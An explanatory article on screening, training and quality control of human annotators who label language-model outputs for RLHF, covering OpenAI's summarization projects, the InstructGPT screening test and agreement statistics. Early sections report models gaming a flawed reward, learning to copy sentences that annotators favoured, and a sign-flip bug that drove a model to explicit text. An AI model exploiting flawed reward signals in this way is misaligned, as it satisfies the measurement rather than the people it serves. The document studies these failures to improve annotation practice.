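# Screening, Qualification Tests and Quality Control for Safety Annotators

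## What quality control of safety annotators has to do

Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, hire people called annotators to judge what those models write. Annotators read a user's message and one or more candidate answers, and say which answer is better or whether an answer is harmful. Developers use the judgments to train the next version of the model and to test it. Quality control covers everything researchers do to make the judgments worth using: choosing the annotators, teaching them, checking their work and dropping those who do it badly. Developers hire many annotators through vendors, companies that recruit and manage annotators for them. A few researchers often depend on dozens or hundreds of annotators, so they can read only a small part of the work themselves.

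Annotators mostly produce labels. A preference label records which answer an annotator judged better. A harmlessness label records whether an annotator judged an answer harmful, or which answer they judged less harmful. Annotators also write text, such as good answers for a model to imitate or messages designed to provoke bad answers.

### From label to behavior

An early OpenAI project shows the route from preference labels to a model's behavior. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed annotators a passage with four possible continuations or summaries and asked for the best one. They then trained a reward model, which gives a score $r(x,y)$ to an answer $y$ to a text $x$. The scores imply a probability that an annotator will pick answer $b$ out of the four:

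$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Finally, the researchers tuned the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Developers can also train a safety classifier directly on harmlessness labels and use it to flag or block harmful text.

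Random and systematic errors affect the reward model very differently. Suppose 90% of careful annotators would prefer answer A to answer B. If a fifth of the team clicks at random, A's share falls to 82% and the gap between the two fitted scores shrinks from 2.2 to 1.5, but A still scores higher, and collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise. If most of the team follows a mistaken rule that favors B, the reward model learns the wrong order, and more labels only reinforce the error.

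Ziegler and colleagues told annotators to penalize inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying. A sentence copied from the source is usually accurate, and copying is very easy to check, so annotators could work fast by looking mainly for copying. The tuned models became what the researchers called "smart copiers", copying whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Annotators preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively. The models may have copied because it was the easiest way to be accurate, but the researchers thought this could not explain why annotators liked the human summaries so little. They concluded that annotators had measured something other than the quality the researchers wanted, and that the researchers' own checks had missed it.

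A bug in the same project gave a cruder demonstration. A code change flipped the sign of the reward while annotators were following instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent.

### Four sources of bad labels

Carelessness is the most familiar source of annotation errors. The annotator understands the task but skims or rushes through items. The resulting errors are mostly scattered, though a tired annotator may fall back on a shortcut, such as always choosing the longer answer.

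Annotators who misunderstand the instructions may work hard but do the wrong task. For example, an annotator might mark every answer about poisons as harmful because the subject is unpleasant, when the instructions ask whether the answer would help someone poison a person. Errors from a misread rule are all in the same direction, so they can do more harm than a larger number of careless mistakes.

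Fraud is taking the money without doing the work, by clicking at random, working under several accounts, or pasting in text from a chatbot. Pasting in chatbot text is now common. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, and 44 of the 100 who had paid online workers for written responses reported seeing AI-generated ones.

Honest disagreement is a different kind of problem, because two attentive annotators can read the same instructions and answers and choose differently without either making a mistake that a test could catch. This is rare in picture labeling, where a photograph either contains a bicycle or doesn't, and a worker who repeatedly misses the bicycle is a bad worker. It is easier to see in safety work when a user asks what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous. One candidate answer gives the figure and a poison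 helpline, and the other gives only the helpline. An annotator who imagines a suicidal reader prefers the second answer, while one who imagines a parent whose child has opened the medicine cabinet prefers the first.

Even experts who designed the task together often disagree. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that their questions had no "unambiguous ground truth", and when they labeled items themselves, they agreed on the best of four options only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A rule that removed anyone who disagreed with a researcher on 40% of items would have removed the other researchers. They thought the disagreement arose because each option tends to have some flaw, and an annotator has to weigh one kind of flaw against another. This makes it hard for honest annotators to label consistently and hard to spot bad annotators quickly. They suggested asking annotators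 to describe what is wrong with an option. Two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both problems are real.

### The stages

Few projects use every stage below. The order follows an annotator's path through a project.

1. A screening test comes before hiring. Researchers give candidates sample items and keep the best performers, to avoid taking on people who lack the care or judgment for the work; OpenAI's test for its InstructGPT models, for example, looked partly at sensitivity to harmful content.
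2. Training takes new annotators through the instructions, with worked examples and feedback. It addresses misunderstanding.
3. A qualification task is sample work that an annotator must pass before starting a particular kind of real work. It catches the person who compares summaries well but cannot judge, say, medical advice.
4. Gold questions are items whose answers the researchers have fixed in advance, usually hidden among the real ones. They catch random clicking and lapses of attention, provided that the fixed answer really is beyond dispute.
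5. A shared pool is a set of items that several annotators label. Comparing the answers exposes an annotator who departs from everyone else, and also the items on which the whole team splits.
6. In tiered review, more trusted reviewers approve, correct or reject the work of others. This stops individual bad labels before they reach the training data.
7. In a spot audit, researchers read a sample of finished work themselves. They can find errors that annotators and reviewers have in common, which comparing annotators with one another will never reveal.
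8. Removal ends the work of annotators who keep failing, and sometimes discards their past labels as well. It limits the damage from a bad annotator, at the risk of losing an honest one with unusual views.

### Agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

Several of these stages need a measure of how far two people agree. The simplest is the agreement rate, the share of items on which they give the same answer. It has a well-known flaw. McHugh (2012), in *Interrater Reliability*, traces the standard remedy to the statistician Jacob Cohen, who pointed out that people who are merely guessing will sometimes guess alike. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

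$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate, and $p_e$ is the rate expected if each annotator assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two annotators, A and B, each label the same 100 answers.

| | B: harmful | B: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 5 | 5 |
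| A: harmless | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 answers, so $p_o = 0.90$. Each calls 10% of answers harmful, so by chance they would both say "harmful" on 1% of items (0.1 × 0.1) and both say "harmless" on 81% (0.9 × 0.9), which makes $p_e = 0.82$. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A third annotator who marked all 100 answers harmless without reading them would also agree with A on 90, but would get a kappa of 0. Harmful answers are often rare in safety work, so a lazy annotator can look reliable if judged by raw agreement alone.

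Kappa is hard to interpret on its own. If A and B had each called half the answers harmful, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80, so values are hard to compare between datasets with different shares of harmful answers. On a widely used scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", but those cut-offs are based on opinion. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, also handles more than two annotators and missing labels.

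High agreement does not prove that labels are good, since annotators who all reward copying will agree with one another very well. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, argue that standard agreement measures are neither necessary nor sufficient for a high-quality set of labels. They applied a statistical model of annotation to word-meaning labels from online workers. The model gave each final label a degree of certainty, which an overall agreement figure cannot do.

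### Where gold questions and repeated labeling came from

Much of this toolkit dates from around 2008, when researchers began sending small language tasks to anonymous workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labor market. The platform already let them restrict a task to workers who had passed a short test, an early form of the qualification task. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, collected 21,690 labels on five tasks for about $26 and compared them with experts' labels. For rating the emotions in news headlines, the average of four workers matched one expert. Two workers were enough for anger and nine for surprise, but ten were too few for fear.

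Snow and colleagues also used items with known expert answers to measure each worker's reliability, and weighted the workers' votes accordingly. In the simplest version, a worker with accuracy $a$ gets a weight of $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. A 90% accurate worker gets a weight of 2.2, a 60% accurate worker gets 0.4, and a worker who guesses at random gets 0. A worker who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote counts toward the opposite answer. Weighting raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points when workers judged whether one sentence follows from another, and by 3.4 points when they put events in order.

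Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, worked out when a majority vote among error-prone labelers is more accurate than a single label. If three people are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time. By their formula, a vote among annotators who are right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time is right 80% of the time. The researcher would do better to use only the best annotator, which is a good argument for screening.

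Gold questions became a routine defense as more workers came only for the pay and some gave arbitrary answers to finish quickly. Writing the questions by hand was slow, so in 2011 David Oleson and colleagues at the crowdsourcing company CrowdFlower proposed in *Programmatic Gold* to generate them automatically by planting known errors in items whose correct answers they already had.

All of this work assumes that each item has a true answer. Sheng and colleagues build this assumption into their model, and for some tasks it holds almost perfectly. When Snow and colleagues asked workers which sense of "president" a sentence used, the majority label differed from the expert label on one item in 177, and on that item the expert label was wrong. With preference labels, the assumption often fails. If three annotators in ten find a response harmful, a majority vote records it as harmless. Weighting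 annotators by accuracy is only as reliable as the researchers' own view of which label is right.

### How much of this researchers report

Published papers seldom describe such checks. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 papers in which people evaluated free-form text written by a model. The papers came from the 2024 and 2025 conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics and its regional chapters, the main venues for language-processing research. Only 6% described any filtering of the data, such as attention checks, while 22% described any quality procedure, such as training the annotators or running a pilot, and 46% reported agreement figures. The most common team size was three people.

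Mei and colleagues were lenient, giving credit for any mention of an item, however thin. On yes-or-no questions about the papers, their own readers matched the lead researchers' answers 81% of the time, but with a kappa of 0.51, which shows the gap between the two agreement measures.

The survey covers text evaluation in general. Only 26 of the 284 papers dealt with safety or with jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training), and the sample did not target the large labeling projects that supply training data. The survey also counts only the checks that researchers reported, and some teams will have run others.

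## OpenAI's summarization projects, 2019 to 2020

OpenAI's 2019 project ended with a model that copied whole sentences, because annotators had rewarded copying. A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues returned to one of the same tasks, summarizing Reddit posts, and overhauled how they hired, trained and checked annotators (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). Six of the nine researchers had worked on the first project. The two projects allow a rough before-and-after comparison of annotator management, though the researchers also changed the models and the format of the questions.

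### Leaving the checks to a vendor

Ziegler and colleagues left recruitment and checking to Scale AI, a vendor. They sent the company short written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had labeled themselves. In the instructions for Reddit posts, they asked for a summary that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense by itself, and they warned against information that was not in the post.

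Scale first taught the task to a few trusted annotators, who labeled a large set of items. Items on which several of them agreed became gold questions. Scale mixed these questions into the work of its freelancers, kept a running estimate of each freelancer's reliability and dropped those who did badly. It also occasionally compared the freelancers' work with a few labels from the researchers.

The gold answers therefore recorded the judgments of Scale's trusted annotators, and only a few lines of instructions and 100 examples connected those judgments to the researchers' own. If the trusted annotators liked copying, a freelancer who also liked it would pass. The gold questions also became easier to spot as training changed how the model wrote, because they still used text from the original model.

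Afterwards, two researchers labeled 100 questions that five annotators had each answered. The table shows how often two people picked the same option out of four.

| | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Two annotators | 38% (±2) | 46% (±2) |
| A researcher and an annotator | 44% (±5) | 38% (±5) |
| Two researchers | 62% (±5) | 61% (±5) |

These figures come from the paper's appendix and conflict with the main text. The main text reports 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and annotators, while the appendix reports those numbers as the agreement between annotators. The appendix is probably right, since it lists every pairing with a margin of error. In both versions, annotators agreed with researchers far less often than researchers agreed with each other.

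When annotators picked the happiest continuation of a story for the sentiment task, they agreed with a researcher slightly more often than with one another, as would happen if their mistakes were scattered. On summaries, they agreed with one another more often than with a researcher, as would happen if they shared a rule that the researchers didn't. The margins of error are wide enough that this could be chance, but it is consistent with how the models turned out. The sentiment model did well after only 5,000 comparisons, while the summary model learned to copy after 60,000.

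### How copying got through

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes the annotators' rule of thumb as "if the summary copies, then select it." The annotators preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post, copied without using a model, to the human-written summary 97% of the time. The researchers thought the same human-written summaries were accurate and conveyed the overall message better.

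Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were factually accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. An annotator who picked the copied text was therefore arguably following the instructions, and firing that person would have been the wrong remedy. The researchers needed to notice the habit and change the instructions, but their arrangement with Scale gave them few chances to do either.

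### Labels in use before anyone had checked them

Ziegler and colleagues made this worse by collecting labels live. A reward model that has seen only a language model's early writing may misjudge its later writing, so they wanted labels on the model's current output. Their system kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for annotators and retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. Scale typically returned a label about 30 minutes after the model wrote the text.

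Scale needed an annotator's answers to several gold questions before it could tell that the person was working badly, and by then some of their labels might already have been used to train the reward model. The researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a training run had finished.

Live collection seemed to improve summaries. In roughly two-thirds of comparisons, annotators preferred the resulting model to one trained on a fixed set of labels. But these annotators came from the same pool whose judgment was in doubt, and the researchers called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the people who had trained it. On the two writing-style tasks, live and fixed collection performed about equally well.

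The researchers decided to work in batches from then on. They would collect a large set of labels, train the reward model on it, tune the language model while keeping the reward model fixed, and then collect the next set of labels on the new model's output. Working in batches leaves time to check the labels before using them. If an annotator is unreliable, the researchers can drop that person's labels and retrain the reward model from scratch, which takes little compute because there are never very many human labels.

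The researchers had already dropped an early format that used scores from 1 to 10, because it made annotators' work hard to check. Good annotators often used the scale differently from each other, and scores drifted as the model's writing changed. If most scores were 7 or 8, an annotator could pass the checks with a simple strategy.

### The 2020 procedure, step by step

Stiennon and colleagues wanted to produce summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and hired annotators because they could not make all the comparisons themselves. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) calls this role "extension", in which annotators extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. If that is the aim, agreement with the researchers is the right test of an annotator, and the researchers may overrule an annotator whenever they like.

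OpenAI's researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They then hired a few annotators to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and drafted instructions for a larger team. The instructions listed six qualities in rough order of weight, starting with whether the summary captures the essence of the post. The researchers acknowledged in the instructions that there were no firm rules for trading one quality against another, which annotators would learn to do through practice and feedback.

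OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports a team of about 80 contractors, recruited through the freelancing site Upwork and two vendors, Scale and Lionbridge. OpenAI paid them by the hour rather than by the comparison, which removed one reason to rush. New annotators went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept the annotators who reached a minimum speed and a minimum rate of agreement with the researchers, but it did not publish either threshold.

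In the main work, annotators first read each summary without seeing the post and wrote down what they thought it meant. They then compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was. The researchers found that the first step exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss. It probably also discouraged shortcuts, because annotators had to read a summary to paraphrase it.

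Most comparisons went to only one annotator, but 10–20% of each person's items came from a shared pool. The researchers used the pool as a crude measure of quality and showed annotators the items on which they had disagreed with others. They also occasionally labeled items themselves and compared each annotator's answers with their own. They kept good annotators for the whole project and fired the weakest. Unlike the later BeaverTails project, they set no formal pass mark for a whole batch of labels.

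Annotators could ask questions in a shared chat room, come to office hours, or talk through disagreements on video calls. Researchers can tell from an agreement rate that an annotator's judgments differ from theirs, but they need to talk to the annotator to learn whether the annotator misread a rule or noticed something the researchers missed.

The researchers also checked whether annotators' standards drifted over time. Most batches included some comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from a model trained to imitate them. A change in how often annotators preferred the human-written summaries would have suggested drift, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

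All this took thousands of annotator hours and a good deal of researcher time, so the team could not collect human-written summaries on the same scale for comparison. A commenter in a forum thread about the project, also titled *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, argued that people who work with annotators already knew the value of clear guidelines and close contact, and that other researchers used anonymous online workers because they lacked the time and money to do better.

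### What improved

On the comparisons that the researchers labeled most heavily, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4). Stiennon and colleagues excluded items on which either person had no preference, which probably raises both figures.

Annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. The 77% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that nearly a quarter of the labels were wrong, and it would be unreasonable to expect an annotator to match a given researcher more often than another researcher does. The 73% is not a fixed limit, though. Researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, 80% of the easiest, and 95% of those they had discussed with each other. Discussion may have cleared up things that one of them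 had overlooked, or one may have given way.

The raw agreement rates from 2019 and 2020 are not comparable, because guessing would give 25% agreement with the four options used in 2019 and 50% with the two used in 2020. After a correction for guessing like the one in Cohen's kappa, agreement between researchers on summaries was almost the same in both projects, at 0.48 and 0.46. Agreement between researchers and annotators rose from 0.17 (or 0.28, using the main text's figure for 2019) to 0.54. The task was about as hard for the researchers as before, but annotators now agreed with researchers at least as much as researchers agreed with each other.

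Hiring, pay, training, question format and timing all changed at once, so no one can say how much each contributed. Agreement with researchers was lower when averaged over the whole training set, at 73% (±3). It ranged from about 65% for the weakest annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best annotators on the easiest.

The larger of the two main models also copied less after training on summaries. By one measure of overlapping word pairs, 46% of its Reddit summaries matched the post, down from 61% before that training. Better annotation explains only part of the drop, because the researchers now started from a model that had already learned to imitate human summaries. In 2019, that starting point alone had cut whole-sentence copying on Reddit from 71% to 6%.

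Annotators still tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models ended up writing the longest ones the rules allowed. People preferred the larger model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, or 65% after correcting for length.

When the team moved to news articles, annotators preferred an article's first three sentences to the published highlights that served as the human summary, much as they had in 2019. The researchers reviewed 143 of these comparisons and read the annotators' explanations. Annotators had strongly preferred the copied sentences in 20 cases. In 13 of those, the highlights left out a key point, and in 10 they contained information that was not in the article. The researchers concluded that the annotators had been reasonable, so the 2019 annotators may also have been partly right about news. The 2020 annotators rated simple copying poorly on Reddit posts, which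 suggests that the 2019 annotators had been taking a shortcut on those posts.

### What a vote of three adds

Annotators agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons in the training set, so Stiennon and colleagues expected that combining several labels would give a more reliable one. On items with enough labels, a single annotator agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority vote of three annotators agreed with them 77%.

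That is less than simple probability predicts. If each annotator matches the researchers with probability $p$, and their errors are independent, the majority of three matches with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

For $p = 0.72$ this is 0.37 + 0.44, or about 81%. The vote gained five points instead of nine.

One possible reason is that annotators make mistakes on the same items. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that errors in preference data typically depend on the item, with more disagreement over complex or ambiguous prompts. Suppose that annotators choose at random on 45% of comparisons and are right 90% of the time on the rest. A single annotator is then right 72% of the time, but a vote of three is right only 76% of the time, because voting cannot improve random choices. Stiennon and colleagues print one such comparison, which they selected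 as a hard case. It concerns a bride-to-be without a mother who is anxious about shopping for a dress with her future mother-in-law. One summary covers her worries broadly but gets a detail wrong, and the other is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and causing offense. Four annotators chose the first and three chose the second, which a majority vote would record simply as a win for the first.

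Another possible reason is that the researchers' answers are themselves unreliable. Suppose every comparison does have a better summary, and a researcher picks it with probability $r$. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$r^2 + (1-r)^2 = 0.73$$

which gives $r \approx 0.84$. Even a perfect annotator would then match a researcher only 84% of the time. An annotator who matches one 72% of the time is really right about 82% of the time. Three such annotators, with independent errors, would reach the right answer by majority 92% of the time and match a researcher 78% of the time, almost exactly what happened.

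Agreement between annotators helps test these explanations. If the researchers were always right and annotators erred independently, two annotators who each matched the researchers 72% of the time would agree with each other only 60% of the time. They agreed 72% of the time, so at least one of the assumptions is wrong. If the researchers also made mistakes and all errors were independent, the predicted agreement would be 71%, close to the observed figure. On the heavily labeled subset, however, the same model predicts 83% agreement between annotators, but they agreed only 69% of the time. The figures come from different sets of items and have wide margins of error, so they don't show how much of the shortfall comes from shared errors and how much from the researchers' own mistakes.

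On that heavily labeled subset, a vote of three or more annotators matched a researcher 84% of the time (±3), more often than a second researcher did. Still, the team usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover as many comparisons as possible. They estimated that doubling the training data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so spending the money for triple-labeling on three times as many comparisons instead would add a little under two points. They did not test whether triple-labeling a smaller set would have done better.

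### Filtering did not help

Stiennon and colleagues also tried to improve the data by discarding some labels. For each annotator, they found the confidence level above which labels should match the researchers' 80% of the time on average. Labels below that level were less useful for training the reward model, but including them was still better than dropping them. Excluding annotators with lower agreement rates did not help either. The researchers reported these results in a few sentences, without figures.

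The result is less surprising given that even the weakest annotators on the hardest comparisons matched the researchers about 65% of the time, well above guessing. Under the weighting that Snow and colleagues used in 2008, a 65% accurate annotator gets a weight of 0.6 and an 85% accurate one gets 1.7. Removing the weaker annotator sets the lower weight to zero and discards useful information. The researchers had already fired the worst performers, so their finding does not cover people who click at random. It also does not cover cases where most of the team shares a mistaken rule.

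Later work with the same kind of data broadly supports them. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adopted their set-up and trained reward models on comparisons with different levels of agreement. Training only on low-agreement comparisons gave clearly the worst model, but training on a mixture of levels gave the best, ahead of training only on high-agreement comparisons. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports a reproduction of the 2020 project in which a small reward model predicted 77% of the labels in one batch but only 51%, about chance, in another, a difference that a project-wide average can hide. The paper also describes as surprising its finding that reward models did well on labels at both ends of the confidence scale. This result is expected if, as the description of the scale suggests, a 1 meant strong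 confidence in one summary and a 9 strong confidence in the other, because both ends would then record firm judgments.

Filtering preference data can improve a model if the filter is good enough. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 automatic cleaning methods on four datasets and scored the resulting models with a separate reward model. Only one method raised the average score on all four datasets. It removed a comparison when more than half of a committee of six reward models disagreed with its label. On one dataset, ten of the 13 methods made the model worse. Reversing suspect labels instead of removing them often did serious damage. A result from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) may help explain why. People agreed with 92% of the labels reversed by the project's two-model filter, but with only 57% of those reversed by a single older reward model, which was barely better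 than guessing and so introduced new errors while correcting others.

### Whose judgment counts

The commenter in the forum thread raised another problem. The annotators who supplied the training labels seem also to have judged the finished models, and people may well prefer a model tuned to their own taste. Stiennon and colleagues reported 73% agreement (±3) between annotators and researchers on those final judgments. That makes it less likely that the annotators had preferences the researchers didn't share, but no agreement rate can reveal problems that both the researchers and the annotators they trained overlook.

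Treating researchers' labels as the "gold standard" may not matter much for summaries. But the researchers warned that it is probably not appropriate for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do, and that developers should hire annotators from the groups the technology will affect. Judging harm is one of those tasks, and OpenAI faced it in its next project, InstructGPT, where it tested candidates before hiring them.

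## The InstructGPT screening test

InstructGPT was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model trained to follow users' instructions. In January 2022 OpenAI made it the default model for developers building on its technology. The annotators had a much broader job than judging summaries. They compared answers to prompts that customers had typed into an OpenAI web page for trying out its models. The prompts included requests for stories, rewrites, translations and advice, and occasionally touched on controversial or sensitive subjects.

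*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI tested candidates for this work. The researchers wanted people who were "sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups" and good at spotting potentially harmful answers. They also checked whether candidates' judgments agreed with their own before adding them to the team, whereas OpenAI had checked its summarization annotators' agreement during training.

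### The four criteria

| What the candidate did | How the researchers judged it | Soft cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged sensitive text | Agreement with the researchers' own flags | 75% |
| Ranked several answers to a customer's request | Agreement with the researchers' own labels | 75% |
| Wrote replies to sensitive prompts | Average rating on a scale from 1 to 7 | 6 |
| Named the topics and cultural groups for which they could identify sensitive speech | Subjective judgment | None |

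For the flagging test, the researchers assembled a set of prompts and model answers and marked the sensitive ones themselves. They counted as sensitive anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental and political text. Sensitivity in this sense differs somewhat from harm, since it includes a fair-minded answer about abortion but may not include a cheerful answer that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine.

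The ranking test was closest to the everyday work. Candidates put several answers to a real customer request in order of overall quality.

The writing test used a small set of prompts that needed nuanced replies. Candidates can earn credit for a good idea that the researchers hadn't thought of, which is impossible on a test of agreement. But an average can hide a serious lapse, since someone who scores 7 on four replies and 2 on the fifth still averages 6. The test predates ChatGPT, and a candidate today could have a chatbot write the replies.

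The researchers added the fourth criterion because they wanted the team as a whole to recognize sensitive content in many areas, but could not legally hire contractors based on demographics. They asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable with. It would be hard to set a pass mark for this question because the value of an answer depends on who else is on the team. For example, a tenth person who knows American politics adds less than the first person who knows Bangladeshi politics.

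Ouyang and colleagues looked for candidates who did well on all four criteria, using anonymized data. They made the final choice subjectively, so a candidate just below a cutoff could still be selected. They did not publish the number of candidates, the length of the tests, the share of sensitive items or how often they made exceptions.

### The team and its work

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, half as many as for the summarization project. The researchers kept the team small so they could stay in close contact with people doing the task full-time. As in the summarization project, they trained the contractors, gave them written instructions and used a shared chat room. They revised the instructions as they learned what they wanted to measure and found confusing or inconsistent passages.

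Annotators wrote example answers and ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. The reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts. If 40 people shared these equally, each ranked answers to about 830 prompts and supplied at least about 5,000 comparisons, ignoring ties. To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons. A poor annotator could therefore have supplied a fortieth of the data, mostly with nobody else's labels to check it against, which made the screening test important.

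Nineteen annotators answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. All of them agreed that the instructions made their task clear, 58% of them strongly. Yet members of the team disagreed with each other on more than a quarter of comparisons. Either the respondents overestimated how well they understood the instructions, or people who understand the same instructions still often prefer different answers.

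About three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and nine in ten had a university degree. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and 53% of respondents gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI developers disclose about their methods, mistakenly reports that last figure as the share of the team located in Southeast Asia. *Decoding Alignment* found no further information on how OpenAI chose annotators for GPT-4 and its follow-up work, so the 2022 test remains the company's best-documented one.

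### How someone who flags nothing can pass

The 75% cutoff for flagging means little unless one knows how many of the items were sensitive. Suppose the researchers marked 20 of 100 items as sensitive and the other 80 as harmless. A candidate who flags nothing agrees with the researchers on 80 items and passes. A second candidate who flags 18 of the 20 sensitive items, but also 25 harmless ones, agrees with them on 18 + 55 = 73 items and fails.

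| | Sensitive items flagged | Harmless items flagged | Agreement rate | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 80% | 0 |
| Flags too much | 18 of 20 | 25 of 80 | 73% | 0.41 |

For safety work, the second candidate is the better hire. A short conversation about what counts as sensitive might stop them from flagging too much, while the first candidate has shown no ability to recognize sensitive text.

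A candidate who flags nothing will pass a 75% cutoff if no more than a quarter of the items are sensitive. Annotators marked only 6.9% of the prompts in the reward model's training set as sensitive, although they did not fill in every field for every prompt. On a test with that mix, a candidate who flagged nothing would score about 93%. But the researchers built their test set specially and may well have included many more sensitive items. If half the items were sensitive, a candidate who flagged nothing, or everything, would score 50% and fail.

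The other criteria also offered some protection. A candidate who flagged nothing still had to rank answers well and write good replies to sensitive prompts, and researchers who looked through the results by hand would probably have noticed the missing flags. A team that relied on the cutoff alone would lack this protection, but it could fix the problem without collecting more labels by calculating separately how many sensitive items and how many harmless items each candidate flagged.

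### How long the test needs to be

Candidates can also pass or fail by luck. Suppose a candidate would agree with the researchers on a share $p$ of an endless supply of similar items. On a test of $n$ items with a pass mark of $m$, the chance of passing is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=m}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

On a 50-item test with a 75% cutoff, a candidate needs to match the researchers on at least 38 items. The table gives the chance of passing for candidates whose true agreement is 70% and 80%. The test lengths are illustrative because OpenAI did not publish the real one.

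| Number of items | Items needed to pass | True agreement 70% | True agreement 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 19 | 34% | 78% |
| 50 | 38 | 22% | 81% |
| 100 | 75 | 16% | 91% |
| 200 | 150 | 7% | 97% |

A 50-item test admits more than a fifth of the candidates who should fail and turns away almost a fifth of those who should pass. Both errors are much rarer with 200 items.

The damage also depends on who applies. If three-quarters of applicants have a true agreement of 70% and the rest have 80%, the weaker applicants make up 45% of those who pass the 50-item test but only 18% of those who pass the 200-item test.

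OpenAI had cutoffs for both flagging and ranking. If each test had 50 items and chance errors on the two tests were independent, a candidate with a true score of 70% on both would pass both 5% of the time. A candidate with a true score of 80% on both would pass both only 66% of the time, so strict cutoffs would reject about a third of the people the researchers wanted. This is a good reason to treat the cutoffs as soft and look again at candidates who narrowly miss one of them.

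The calculation assumes that the items are independent, which is doubtful for rankings. A candidate who misunderstands one request may get many of the comparisons in that ranking wrong. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled comparisons into the reward model's training data as if they were independent, the model overfitted because comparisons from the same ranking were so closely related. Researchers would therefore learn much less about a candidate from two hundred comparisons taken from a few long rankings than one would expect from the table.

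Lengthening an agreement test adds little work for researchers. They label each new item once and can use it for every candidate, so going from 50 items to 200 takes 150 more labels however many people apply. Candidates spend four times as long on the test, and an employer who pays for that time pays four times as much. The work of grading written replies grows with the number of candidates, because a researcher has to read and rate each one.

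Other teams have published the length of their tests, which were short. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a project on simulating human feedback, used 25 questions. Its five student authors first labeled a shared set of comparisons and picked questions on which most of them agreed. They then hired the 16 candidates who matched their answers most often. They later dropped one who agreed with the language model GPT-4 only about half the time, far less than the others.

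The test in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023), a project that hired annotators to compare finished models, had only ten questions. Four researchers had labeled answers to 200 prompts, and they chose ten on which all four agreed but the better answer was not obvious at a glance. Candidates had to agree with them more than 85% of the time, which meant scoring at least nine out of ten. Someone whose true agreement is 70% would pass about 15% of the time, and someone guessing at random would pass about 1% of the time. If all 1,000 applicants had guessed, about 11 would still have passed, and the researchers hired only 29 people. They also asked candidates to explain each choice and rejected those whose reasons were incoherent, which probably did more to keep out guessers than the score did.

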